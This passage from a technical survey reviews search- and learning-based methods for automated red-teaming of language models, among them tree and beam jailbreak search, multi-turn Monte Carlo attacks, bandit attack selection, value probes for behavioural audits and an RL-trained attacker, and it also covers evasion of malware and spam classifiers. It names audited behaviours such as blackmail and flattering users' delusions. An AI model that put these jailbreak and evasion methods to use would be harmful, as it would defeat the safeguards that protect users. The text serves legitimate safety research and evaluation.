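Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, also search over single prompts, but theirs consist of ordinary sentences. In their method, TAP, each node contains one prompt and a record of the earlier prompts on its branch, with the target's replies and their scores. Only the attacker's language model sees this record, and the target receives each prompt without it. Each round has four steps:

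1. The attacker's model, Vicuna-13B, writes four new versions of every prompt the planner has kept.
2. GPT-4 deletes the versions that no longer ask for the same information.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, the planner keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores.

This is a beam search with a width of ten and at most ten rounds. It can make up to $4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$ calls to the target, although most searches end much sooner. It ranks each prompt by the answer that prompt has just received, so it doesn't look ahead.

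The main baseline is PAIR, which also uses a language model to refine prompts but does not branch or delete candidates. PAIR's designers recommend running many short chains of three queries each. Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR, TAP and two reduced versions of TAP on 50 harmful requests to GPT-4-Turbo.

| Method | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
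| TAP without branching, run 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

The third row shows whether branching works better than repeated attempts. Without branching, TAP makes far fewer queries, so the researchers ran this version 40 times and counted a request as a success if any run succeeded. It still succeeded much less often than the full method.

However, the runs without branching must have been very short. They failed on 52% of requests and averaged 33.1 queries per request overall, so failed requests used at most about 64 queries each, or 1.6 per run, although each run could have made ten. This is probably because a run ended when GPT-4 deleted its only prompt as off-topic. The result therefore shows that a tree works better than many very short chains, but leaves open whether it works better than a few long ones.

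The comparison with PAIR has a similar weakness, because the two methods had different query limits. PAIR failed on every request to Llama-2 after an average of 60 queries, which must have been its full budget. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests with an average of 116 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 24% with 55. Some of TAP's advantage there may come from the extra queries. That explanation is less likely for GPT-4-Turbo, where TAP used fewer than half as many queries as PAIR.

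Against GPT-4-Turbo with a filter on its output, TAP succeeded on 80% of requests and PAIR on 22%. But PAIR averaged only 15.3 queries in this test, so its failed attempts can't have averaged more than about 20 queries, a third of the budget it used on Llama-2.

Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide the search and to judge which attacks succeeded. They also labelled the answers themselves and found a similar pattern.

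### Looking several turns ahead

TAP would give a harmless opening message a low score, even if it made a later message more likely to succeed. Yan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to find such openings. Each node in their tree is a conversation. For each action, the planner chooses one of three general types of conversational move, and a language model writes a message of that type.

In each trial, the planner continues the conversation until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a node's average reward estimates how often conversations that pass through it succeed. An early message can therefore have a high value even if the reply to it is harmless. Running $N$ trials of up to $T$ turns can require up to $2NT$ calls to the target, including the test after each turn.

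Yan and colleagues tested their method against five targets on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded on 37.8% of requests on average, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack, the best earlier multi-turn method in the comparison, and 3.1% for asking directly. They report that their method doubled the best earlier success rate on GPT-4o and multiplied it by six on Claude 3.5, but these two figures come from different benchmarks. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 19.5% to only 24% on GPT-4o, and from 1% to 6% on Claude 3.5.

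It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead. In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, removing any one of the three types of move reduced success on HarmBench from 35.8% to about 30%. This shows that the proposal policy matters, but every version kept the tree search, so the ablation does not measure the effect of looking ahead. Efficiency is also hard to compare because it was measured in iterations. One iteration of this search can contain a whole conversation, while an iteration of another method may require fewer calls.

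Shorter simulations require less computation. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) search conversations that contain both text and images. After their planner adds a turn, it simulates at most $k$ further turns, and an evaluator scores the target's replies from 1 to 5. The reward is $(s-1)/4$, where $s$ is the last score. This rewards partial progress, while a reward of 0 or 1 treats every failure the same. They used the search to collect 756 unsafe dialogues for training a content filter, not to compare search methods.

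### An estimate in place of simulations

A planner can also use a language model to estimate how promising a branch is. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. The attacker's question stays the same, and the tree branches over the agent's next steps, such as searching, extracting evidence or answering. The planner therefore looks for agent behaviour that leads to a harmful answer, rather than for a better message to send the agent.

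Each node contains the question and the agent's searches and results so far. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each proposed step from 0 to 1 based on how well it hides the harmful purpose and how likely it is to lead to a harmful answer. This score replaces the average reward in the confidence formula the planner uses to choose branches. The planner runs 48 simulations per question, each with at most six steps. The agent in these simulations was based on Qwen2.5-7B.

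Shen and colleagues describe the estimate as a replacement for compute-heavy simulations, but their algorithm still completes each trajectory. It uses the estimates to choose branches and the final results to mark risky steps for later safety training. The search took 15.7 GPU hours, compared with 23.8 for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. These figures may not include DeepSeek's computation, since the paper mentions calls to outside models.

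They also compared three ways of collecting trajectories. They trained the agent on the same amount of data from each and measured how often it then gave harmful answers to three sets of requests. Lower percentages are better.

| Source of training data | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.3% | 32.3% | 86.8% | 52.1% |
| Random trajectories | 20.5% | 21.7% | 42.2% | 28.1% |
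| Ordinary tree search | 15.1% | 15.3% | 33.4% | 21.3% |
| Search guided by estimates | 14.1% | 16.6% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Random trajectories alone produced 24 of the 34 percentage points of improvement. Tree search added about seven, and the estimates another three. The advantage of the estimates comes almost entirely from WildTeaming, and ordinary tree search did slightly better on StrongREJECT.

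This test separates tree search from random attempts, but it measures how useful the trajectories are for training, not how often the attacks succeed. Varied attacks of moderate strength could make better training data than stronger but similar attacks.

The search also depends on the quality of DeepSeek's estimates. On a sample of 48 states, DeepSeek and a panel of five AI safety researchers agreed 85% of the time on whether a step was high-risk. Another language model agreed with DeepSeek on 75% of 208 states. *Value Probes* uses a trained value function instead of a prompted language model.

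### Choosing between whole attacks

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, plan at a higher level. They built their system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which attacking teams tried to break coding assistants that other teams defended. Their planner chooses between seven ready-made types of attack rather than searching a tree. It uses the chosen type for a whole conversation, then updates that type's success rate according to a judge's verdict.

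This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The confidence formula from tree search was originally developed for this problem, and here the planner uses it for a single repeated choice. Horal and colleagues compared it with three other rules. Each rule started with the results of 200 exploratory attacks, divided equally between the attack types, and was then used to choose 200 more.

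| Rule for choosing an attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each type in turn | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Best type so far, with some random choices | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Highest confidence bound | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each type, given the results so far, and picks the type with the highest draw.

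The improvement comes from learning which attacks work and using them more often. More attempts can't explain it, since every rule had 200, and neither can looking ahead, since the rules never consider how one message affects the next. Learning which attacks work helped most against Claude, where taking the types in turn wasted most of the attempts. On the other two targets, the differences between the three adaptive rules are too small to rank them, since a success rate of 85% over 200 attacks has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

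Horal and colleagues chose the confidence bound partly because it kept the attacks varied. Against Llama, the rule that mostly repeated the best attack type so far used one type for 147 of its 200 attacks. They also tried a second planner to choose among ten harmful topics, but the success rate rose from 84% to at most 87.5%. Five attack types used these topics, and each of the 50 combinations had its own record, so the planner had little data on each.

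A judge that wrongly reports successes can make the planner repeat an attack that doesn't work. For malicious code, the team therefore chose a judge that was right in 88% of the cases it flagged, although it missed a quarter of the real successes. Another judge missed only about 1% of them but was right in 63% of the cases it flagged.

In the competition, the system's success rate rose from 27.8% in the first tournament to 34.9% in the second, when the team introduced the planner. But the team also added three types of attack between the tournaments, and the defending models had changed.

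### Looking ahead or trying more often

To measure the value of looking ahead, a tester would have to keep the proposal policy, the judge and the number of calls fixed and change only how the planner chooses branches. Horal and colleagues nearly do this, but their planner doesn't look ahead. Shen and colleagues compare search methods directly, but measure the effect on training.

The evidence is stronger that attackers benefit from using the target's earlier replies. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker that queries the target repeatedly with one that uses the same number of queries for independent attempts. The repeated-query attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. It could branch between different messages but didn't have to follow any particular search algorithm, so the result shows the value of feedback more than the value of tree search.

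*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) varies the number of parallel attempts and the number of rounds separately. The attack targets programs that operate graphical interfaces by adding distracting elements to the screen. Against one target, a single attempt succeeded in 11.1% of cases after the first round, while three parallel attempts succeeded in 24.2%. After five rounds of refinement, the figures were 49.2% and 51%, so the extra parallel attempts added little by then.

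How a planner organises its options can also matter. *TreeTeaming* (2026) attacks models that read text and images, and arranges its strategies in a tree. Replacing the tree with an unstructured list, under the same limits on strategies and attempts, reduced the success rate and variety of attacks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* found that tree search explored many low-quality dialogues when it did not prune poor branches.

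Comparisons between papers are less reliable because they often involve different query budgets. *REPRO* (2026) copies its baseline figures from the original publications and acknowledges this problem. It describes PAIR as designed for about 20 queries per request, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues let it use up to 60. Another baseline could use up to 10,000. REPRO's method needed a median of 24 queries, but as many as 5,589 for one request. The paper leaves a comparison with equal budgets to future work.

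## Learned guidance for the search

A prompted language model can guide an attack planner without special training, but each of its estimates costs another call. A planner can instead learn from earlier attacks which branches tend to succeed. Training can supply three kinds of guidance:

- a ranking, which predicts which actions will be useful before the planner has tried any of them;
- a value function, which estimates how well the attack can still go once the planner has seen the result of an action;
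- a proposal policy, which produces the actions themselves.

### How each kind changes the search

Suppose a spam filter scores a message 0.9 and lets through messages that score below 0.5. The attacker can make two edits in a row, choosing A, B or C each time. Edit A lowers the score to 0.7 and B lowers it to 0.8. Edit C leaves it at 0.9, but C followed by B lowers it to 0.4, because B works best on wording that C introduces. No other pair of edits succeeds. The tree contains three messages with one edit and nine with two.

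| Method | Messages tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test every message | up to 12 | succeeds with C, then B |
| Keep the message with the lowest spam score | 6 | follows A and fails |
| Test only the edit that a learned ranking puts first | 2 | succeeds with C, then B |
| Keep the message with the best learned value | 6 | succeeds with C, then B |
| Test two edits from a learned proposal policy | 2 | succeeds with a new edit, D |

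The last three rows assume that the training went well. A learned ranking saves calls to the target, but if it puts C last, the planner never tests C and so cannot detect the mistake. A value function saves no calls at the first step, since the planner tests all three edits before choosing one. It only changes which message the planner keeps. A proposal policy changes the tree, since it can write messages that the list of edits doesn't allow.

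Rankings, policies and value functions overlap in practice. A ranking can take later steps into account if it scores each action by the value of the state it is likely to lead to, and a ranking expressed as probabilities is a policy.

### Why a learned estimate gives no guarantee

A*'s guarantee of finding a shortest path depends on an admissible heuristic, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Networks usually learn by minimizing squared error, which penalizes overestimates as much as underestimates of the same size. If a network can't distinguish two inputs whose shortest attack paths have lengths 2 and 6, the estimate with the smallest squared error is 4, which is too high for the first input.

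In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay trains networks to solve puzzles and multiplies the penalty for overestimates by 100. In the example, the best estimate would then be about 2.04, still slightly too high. Sahay therefore subtracts a safety margin equal to the largest overestimate found on a set of validation puzzles. This would restore the guarantee if no other puzzle had a larger overestimate, but nobody can check every state of a large graph.

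The margin can be too small even for the validation puzzles. Sahay creates them by scrambling a solved puzzle, and uses the number of scrambling moves in place of the true distance, which is unknown. If a puzzle scrambled with ten moves takes only six to solve, an estimate of eight is two moves too high but still passes the check. Using the scrambling count can only make the margin smaller, though Sahay describes the margin as conservative.

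The tests found no overestimates, and the learned heuristics reduced the number of expanded states by up to 83% on a small Rubik's Cube, where the hand-made heuristic was zero everywhere. On a sliding-tile puzzle, which already had a good heuristic, the reduction was only 1.9%. Most targets of an attack planner are like the cube, because nobody has a useful lower bound for them.

A small overestimate does only limited damage. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that the plan's extra cost is at most the largest overestimate along a cheapest plan, provided that A* may expand an input again when it finds a cheaper path there. The proof for admissible heuristics needs only a small change. Let $n$ again be the input on the open list that lies on a cheapest plan and that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost. If the heuristic is at most $\Delta$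 too high on that plan, then

$$g(n) + h(n) \le g(n) + (c^* - g(n)) + \Delta = c^* + \Delta,$$

so A* removes $n$ from the list before any successful input that costs more than $c^* + \Delta$. To turn this into a guarantee, however, a tester would have to know $\Delta$.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to reproduce tables of exact distances for simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube. When they used a loss that discourages overestimates, about one estimate in a million was too high. They could count these errors because the tables contained the correct distances. A tester who had such a table for a spam filter wouldn't need to search, because the table would already give the shortest sequence of changes that would get each message past it.

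When an attacker doesn't need an optimal plan, how the heuristic ranks states matters more than the size of its estimates. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that greedy best-first search depends only on this ranking. So does beam search, which would keep the same candidates if every estimate were doubled. The learned attack planners below mostly use beam search.

### Learning which edits to try

URET, a toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues, models an attack as a path through a graph of edits. The tester can choose three parts of the planner separately: a scoring function that measures how close an input is to success, a ranking algorithm that selects which edits to try from that input, and a search algorithm that selects which of the results to keep.

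One scoring function is the target's loss, which grows as the target's answer moves further from its original one. The other is for testers who already have an attack in feature space, and measures how close the edited object's features are to those the attack computed.

For ranking, the tester has four options:

- pick edits at random;
- apply every edit and score each result, which is slow but accurate;
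- look up the average effect that each edit had on a sample of training inputs, whatever the current input is;
- ask a trained network, which takes the current input into account.

The network learns by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total reward of an action, including what it makes possible later. In the standard form, if an action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, the network adjusts its estimate towards

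$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $Q(s', a')$ is its own current estimate for the next action. Here the reward comes from the scoring function. Deep Q-learning normally deals with a handful of actions, and a domain name of ten letters and digits has about 750 possible one-character edits. Eykholt and colleagues therefore generate a random sequence of edits for each training input and use it as a worked answer. Early in training, many of the actions come from this sequence or from random choice, and later most come from the network itself.

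They tested the toolkit on three kinds of target. The first was a set of five classifiers that approve or reject mortgage applications. The planner could change up to two of seven categories, such as the applicant's age group or the length of the loan, and kept the five best candidates. Each cell gives the share of 2,000 applications on which the attack succeeded and the average time per application.

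| Classifier | Random | Every edit | Lookup table | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 38%, 0.001 s | 92%, 0.010 s | 89%, 0.002 s | 81%, 0.018 s |
| Boosted trees | 14%, 0.003 s | 58%, 0.044 s | 26%, 0.026 s | 52%, 0.058 s |
| Logistic regression | 34%, 0.002 s | 100%, 0.007 s | 69%, 0.007 s | 88%, 0.020 s |
| Random forest | 27%, 0.352 s | 100%, 1.462 s | 70%, 1.177 s | 86%, 0.042 s |
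| Neural network | 36%, 0.198 s | 100%, 0.724 s | 94%, 0.369 s | 71%, 0.297 s |

Eykholt and colleagues present learned ranking as a way to trade some success for speed. It did this for the random forest, where the trained network made the search 35 times faster but lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points. On the first three classifiers, which run so quickly that there was no time to save, the search was slower and less successful with the trained network than when it tried every edit.

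The problem is also very small. The seven categories allow 22 single changes and 185 pairs, so a program could test every permitted application in at most 207 runs of the classifier. A learned ranking is more useful when there are thousands of edits to choose from.

Relying on the trained network also leads testers to overestimate how much an attacker has to change. Successful attacks that used the network needed 1.7 to 2.0 changes on average, while trying every edit produced attacks with 1.0 to 1.1. A tester who relied on the network would have concluded that fooling these classifiers took nearly twice as many changes as it did.

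The second target was a neural network that recognizes domain names generated by malware. The planner could add, replace or delete up to three characters. Eykholt and colleagues ran the attack with both scoring functions.

| Ranking | Scored by loss | Scored by distance to ideal features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23%, 0.09 s | 27%, 0.09 s |
| Every edit | 85%, 0.36 s | 56%, 22.8 s |
| Lookup table | 45%, 0.28 s | 50%, 12.4 s |
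| Trained network | 70%, 0.40 s | 43%, 0.61 s |

The trained network again saved no time with the loss, but with the distance it was 38 times faster than trying every edit and lost 13 points. The success rates may be too favourable to the trained network, because it had learned from all the names in the test set, while the lookup table had used only 500 training inputs.

The last target was a malware detector. The planner, guided by a trained network, produced 38 evasive files from 93 malicious programs. On VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 60 antivirus products, average detection fell from 82% for the original files to 58%. The researchers tried no other ranking method here, so the result is stronger evidence that the detectors can be evaded than that learned ranking helps.

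Eykholt and colleagues then used the planner to improve a defence. In adversarial training, developers add attacks to the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them. The usual attacks on numerical features produce vectors that may not match any real domain name. They compared training on these vectors with training on altered names their planner found. Accuracy under attack is the share of altered names that the classifier still labels correctly.

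| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| With altered feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
| With altered domain names | 92% | 45% |

Training on feature vectors raised accuracy under attack by only 10 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points. Training on real names raised accuracy under attack by 26 points without that loss, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The ranking network had also learned from the original classifier, so retraining it against the improved classifier might uncover attacks that it currently misses.

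Outside researchers can't easily check how much the learned ranking contributed. IBM, where most of the team worked, published the toolkit but withheld the trained ranking and the data for the domain names and malware as proprietary.

### Reading a value from the target's activations

URET's trained network chooses an edit before its effect is known. In a conversation, the target's reply contains much of the information the planner needs, so it makes sense to estimate a branch's value after the reply arrives. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen estimate this value from the target's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

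In an automated audit, one language model, the auditor, talks to a target to see whether it will show some unwanted behaviour. One study of such audits tested 18 behaviours, including blackmail, disregard for animal welfare and flattering the user's delusions. A judge scores each exchange (one message and one reply) from 0 to 1 for how strongly the target shows the behaviour. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, the auditor itself decides whether to continue a conversation or go back and try something else.

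To train the value function, the researchers collected finished audits and worked backwards from the last exchange of each. Let $r(s)$ be the judge's score at state $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the set of continuations that the audit tried from there. The researchers computed two kinds of training value, one from the average continuation and one from the best:

$$V_{\text{mean}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{|C(s)|} \sum_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{mean}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{max}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{max}}(s').$$

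These are versions of the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it. At the end of a conversation, the value is the judge's score. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Suppose that a conversation has no branches and the judge's scores are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Turn | Judge's score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
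| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.92 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.828 | 0.745 |

The opening message gets a value of 0.745 although the reply to it was harmless, because it led to a high score later. If the audit had also tried a second continuation from turn 2, with a value of 0.1, the mean version would give turn 2 a value of $0.9 \times 0.51 = 0.459$, and the max version would leave it at 0.828.

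The values are discounted sums, so they can favour a conversation that shows the behaviour mildly for a long time. Six turns that each score 0.5 have a value of 2.34 at the start, while five harmless turns followed by one that scores 1 have a value of 0.59. The researchers measured an audit's success by its highest single score, which makes the second conversation better. A planner that follows the values closely could therefore choose the wrong branch.

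The next step is to predict these values for conversations that haven't finished. For each exchange, the researchers took the activations at one layer of the target and averaged them over all the tokens, which gives a list of numbers $h_t$. They then found the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_t \left( w \cdot h_t - V_t \right)^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression and leaves the target unchanged. The resulting estimate, $w \cdot h_t$, is called a value probe. The target already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation to a reply. The researchers trained a separate probe for each behaviour and each target, and chose the layer that gave the best predictions on data held out for that choice.

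During an audit, the probe ranks the branches of a beam search over four conversations. At each turn, the auditor writes two possible messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the planner keeps the four conversations with the probe's highest estimates. Over 12 turns, this requires $4 \times 2 \times 12 = 96$ replies from the target.

### Separating the search from the ranking

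Unlike Petri, a planner with a value probe searches several branches in parallel and uses a learned estimate to choose between them. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers also ran the beam search with the four surviving branches picked at random at each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout, and the targets were the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 3. The researchers repeated each audit ten times and gave Petri at least as many tokens as the matching beam search. The table shows the average highest score per audit.

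| Method | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, mean value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, max value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search with random choice scored 0.24 higher than Petri on the smallest target and 0.15 higher on the other two. Ranking by a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. At least three fifths of the improvement came from the structure of the search, and the rest came from the learned value function. Both effects were statistically clear at every target size when the methods were compared behaviour by behaviour.

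The random version still depends on a capable auditor, since it chooses at random among messages that Claude has written. Some of its advantage over Petri may also come from how the researchers measured success. They took the highest score that any exchange received, so an audit with more separate replies has more chances of a high score. Audits matched on the number of tokens can still differ in the number of replies.

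This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the probes and random choice, because both used the same auditor, the same judge and the same number of replies. Most work on searching conversations lacks such a controlled comparison. However, it doesn't show that looking ahead caused the improvement, because none of the methods ranked the branches by how strongly the target was showing the behaviour at that moment. A planner that did so might have improved on random choice by just as much.

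The last row of the table comes close to such a test, but it also relies on a forecast. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predicted how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The planner took the median of three predictions for each of the 96 replies, which added 288 calls per audit. On average, the probes came within 0.05 of this judge at every target size. The judge was slightly ahead of the mean probe on the smallest target and slightly behind it on the largest, where the judge's advantage over random choice was too small to be certain.

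The saving applies only to audits run after the probe has been trained. To train it, the researchers needed finished audits in which a judge had scored every exchange. A tester who wants to examine only one target for one behaviour might do better to use the judge.

The mean and max probes performed similarly except on the smallest target, where the max probe was ahead by 0.04. With only two continuations per conversation, the average and the maximum are usually close. The researchers also suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to represent the difference.

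### Reusing audits of a weaker model

Audits of a well-behaved target contain few high scores to learn from, so the researchers tried to train probes for larger targets on audits of the 4B model. They couldn't reuse the 4B model's probe because the models have different numbers of activations. They had the larger model process the old conversations, including the 4B model's replies, and recorded its activations. They then fitted a new probe to those activations and the old scores.

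On the 12B and 27B models, these probes scored on average within about 0.01 of probes trained on the larger models' own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, from the next generation, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, and beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A tester could therefore have a probe ready soon after a new model appears.

But the tester would still need access to the new model's activations, so anyone who can reach the target only through a company's interface can't use the method. Apart from Gemma 4, all the targets belonged to one generation of one model family, and nobody has tested whether the method works on others.

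The probe also inherits the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to score a certain kind of harmless reply highly, the probe will learn to detect such replies, and the same judge will then count them as successes. *Value Probes* recommends several checks for related problems. One is to score the transcripts again without the name of the behaviour, to check that the label isn't affecting the scores. Another is to train a probe on the scenario alone, before the target's first reply, and confirm that it does no better than chance.

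An earlier experiment in the same project shows how easily a probe can learn the wrong thing. The researchers trained probes to tell conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't, and produced the matched conversations in four ways. They measured how often a probe ranked a conversation with the behaviour above one without it, where guessing would give 50%. Two probes scored 94% on new examples made in the same way as their training examples, but only 51% and 43% on examples made in the other three ways. One had apparently learned the writing style of a second model, and the other the length of the replies. Probes trained on a balanced mixture of all four kinds scored 72% on average.

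### Training the attacker on dialogue trees

A value function can only choose among the messages it is given. DialTree, the system in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trains the model that writes the messages. This attacker model, Llama-3.1-8B, is trained against Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model.

Training begins with 397 example conversations, which teach the attacker to take part at all and to write a short plan before each message. After that, it improves by reinforcement learning. For each of 500 harmful requests, the system grows a tree of conversations:

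1. The attacker writes four different messages for every conversation that is still active.
2. The system deletes messages that are malformed or have strayed from the request.
3. The target answers the rest, and a safety classifier checks whether an answer is harmful. If so, that conversation ends as a success.
4. If more than 32 conversations remain, the system keeps 32 at random and continues, up to five turns.

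Each complete conversation gets a reward of 1 if it succeeded at any turn and 0 if it didn't. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each reward with the others from the same tree. The simplest version subtracts the tree's average reward from each one. If 8 of 32 conversations succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. Training then makes the messages in successful conversations more likely and those in failed ones less likely.

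An opening message shared by several branches is rewarded for those that succeed and penalized for those that fail. Its net reward therefore depends on how often conversations that begin with it succeed, which is roughly what a value function would estimate. If every conversation fails, all the rewards equal the average and the attacker learns nothing, a problem that training against a weak target helps to avoid.

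Most early conversations failed, and because training penalized each failed conversation as a whole, it also discouraged the markers that separate the attacker's plan from its message. The share of malformed conversations rose to nearly 100% within 40 training steps, and the rewards collapsed. Leaving the markers out of the calculation whenever a conversation did worse than average solved the problem.

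During an attack, DialTree's trained attacker holds a single conversation of up to five turns, without any search. It succeeded on 81.5% of the 200 requests in HarmBench, averaged over twelve targets released in 2024 and 2025. The best earlier method in the comparison, X-Teaming, averaged 37.3%. On Claude 4 Sonnet, DialTree succeeded on 71%, while no earlier method exceeded 26%. The attacker was not trained against any of the twelve targets, so what it learned from a very small model also worked on much larger ones. It sent an average of 2.8 queries per request on the ten targets for which the researchers counted them.

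These comparisons allowed each method one attempt per request, which suits an attacker trained beforehand. The 2.8 queries also exclude the training conversations. X-Teaming had reported results for ten attempts. With five attempts on four of the targets, X-Teaming succeeded on 78.9% of requests and DialTree on 99.5%, so the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 21.

GPT-4o judged which attacks had succeeded, and only its highest harmfulness rating counted. Using a separate judge matters because the classifier that supplied the rewards makes many mistakes, which an attacker could learn to exploit. On one benchmark, the classifier flagged 27% of harmless requests as harmful. Three of the researchers rated 132 exchanges themselves and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

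The researchers also trained an attacker without trees, using separate conversations for each request. For this test they used 200 training requests and two messages per branch. The figures below are averages over ten targets, excluding Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-oss-20B.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on separate conversations | 68.8% |
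| Reinforcement learning on trees | 77.3% |

Reinforcement learning without trees accounts for 25 points of the improvement, and the trees add about 9. These figures are uncertain because results vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated DialTree's training five times with different random seeds, the success rate on a single target typically varied by several points, and on Grok-4 the standard deviation was almost 11. The method with trees did better on nine of the ten targets and tied on the other, but all ten results for each method come from one trained attacker, so they aren't independent.

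Deleting poor branches mattered more than growing a tree. Removing both the filter for malformed messages and the filter for irrelevant ones cut the average success rate on three targets from 76% to 51%. Removing only the first cut it to 66%, and removing only the second cut it to 69%. Longer conversations helped up to five turns, but seven were slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to a reward that arrives only at the end. Four messages per branch produced more varied conversations than two, while eight produced many near-duplicates.

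DialTree's attacker could also supply the messages for a search, with a value probe to choose between the branches. DialTree leaves the tree out of the attack to save queries. Its single conversations already succeed so often that a search would gain little on most of these targets. GPT-oss-20B would be a fairer test, because the attacker succeeded on only 53.5% of requests there.

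## Planning with learned models of the target and its environment

A planner that has no copy of the target to run must predict its responses, usually with a model trained on recorded behaviour.

Suppose that an attacker can tamper with a delivery robot's camera image and wants the robot to leave its route. The planner may need up to three kinds of model:

- a surrogate, which stands in for the target and predicts what the robot will do when it sees a given image;
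- a dynamics model, which predicts where the robot will be after it does that;
- an update model, which predicts how the robot's behaviour will change if it goes on learning from what happens to it.

A surrogate usually matches the target on inputs like those in its training data, but a planner searches for unusual inputs, where the two may differ. Because the planner keeps whichever input the surrogate predicts will be most damaging, it tends to pick inputs on which the surrogate overestimates the damage.

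A dynamics model predicts poorly in situations that its training recordings don't cover and when chance events intervene. It also bases later predictions on its own earlier ones, so errors can accumulate. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training agents inside learned models, points out that a model trained to predict well in general isn't necessarily accurate where a decision depends on it. Policies learned in such models often performed much worse after small disturbances in the real environment. An attack planned in such a model could be just as fragile.

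An update model can misrepresent the learning rule or the data that the target will receive next. For example, if the model uses twice the true learning rate, the planner will predict that each doctored example moves the target's parameters twice as far as it does.

### Compounding error and replanning

If a dynamics model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-step prediction is right throughout is

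$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a learned model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 77% chance of predicting every step of a 5-step plan correctly, and a 13% chance for a 40-step plan. Assuming independence is probably generous, because after one mistake the model continues from a state that never occurred. However, some mistakes don't matter to the plan.

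When states are numerical, a model's predictions are rarely exact, so the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 cm and the robot's motion magnifies existing errors by 10% per step. After 20 steps the error is $(1.1^{20} - 1)/0.1 \approx 57$ cm, compared with 20 cm without the magnification.

The usual remedy is model predictive control, in which the planner replans after every observation. It plans a whole sequence but carries out only the first action, then observes the result and plans again. In the first example, a fixed 20-step plan has a 36% chance of going entirely as predicted. An attacker who replans will see one wrong next-step prediction on average in those 20 steps, but can correct for it at the next step.

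Replanning doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The planner still bases each action on a long forecast, and replanning can't undo an irreversible action. The attacker also has to observe the real state during the attack and solve a new planning problem each time they replan. A shorter forecast is more accurate, but the planner may miss a delayed benefit. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proposes a model that predicts the final state directly from a whole sequence of actions, so it relies less on its own intermediate predictions.

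### Luring a game player to a chosen screen

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented what they believed was the first planning-based attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their enchanting attack lures an Atari player to a screen that the attacker has picked. The state is the current screen, and the planner chooses moves as if it held the joystick itself. It then alters the picture so that the player makes the first of those moves. At every step of the game, the planner does the following:

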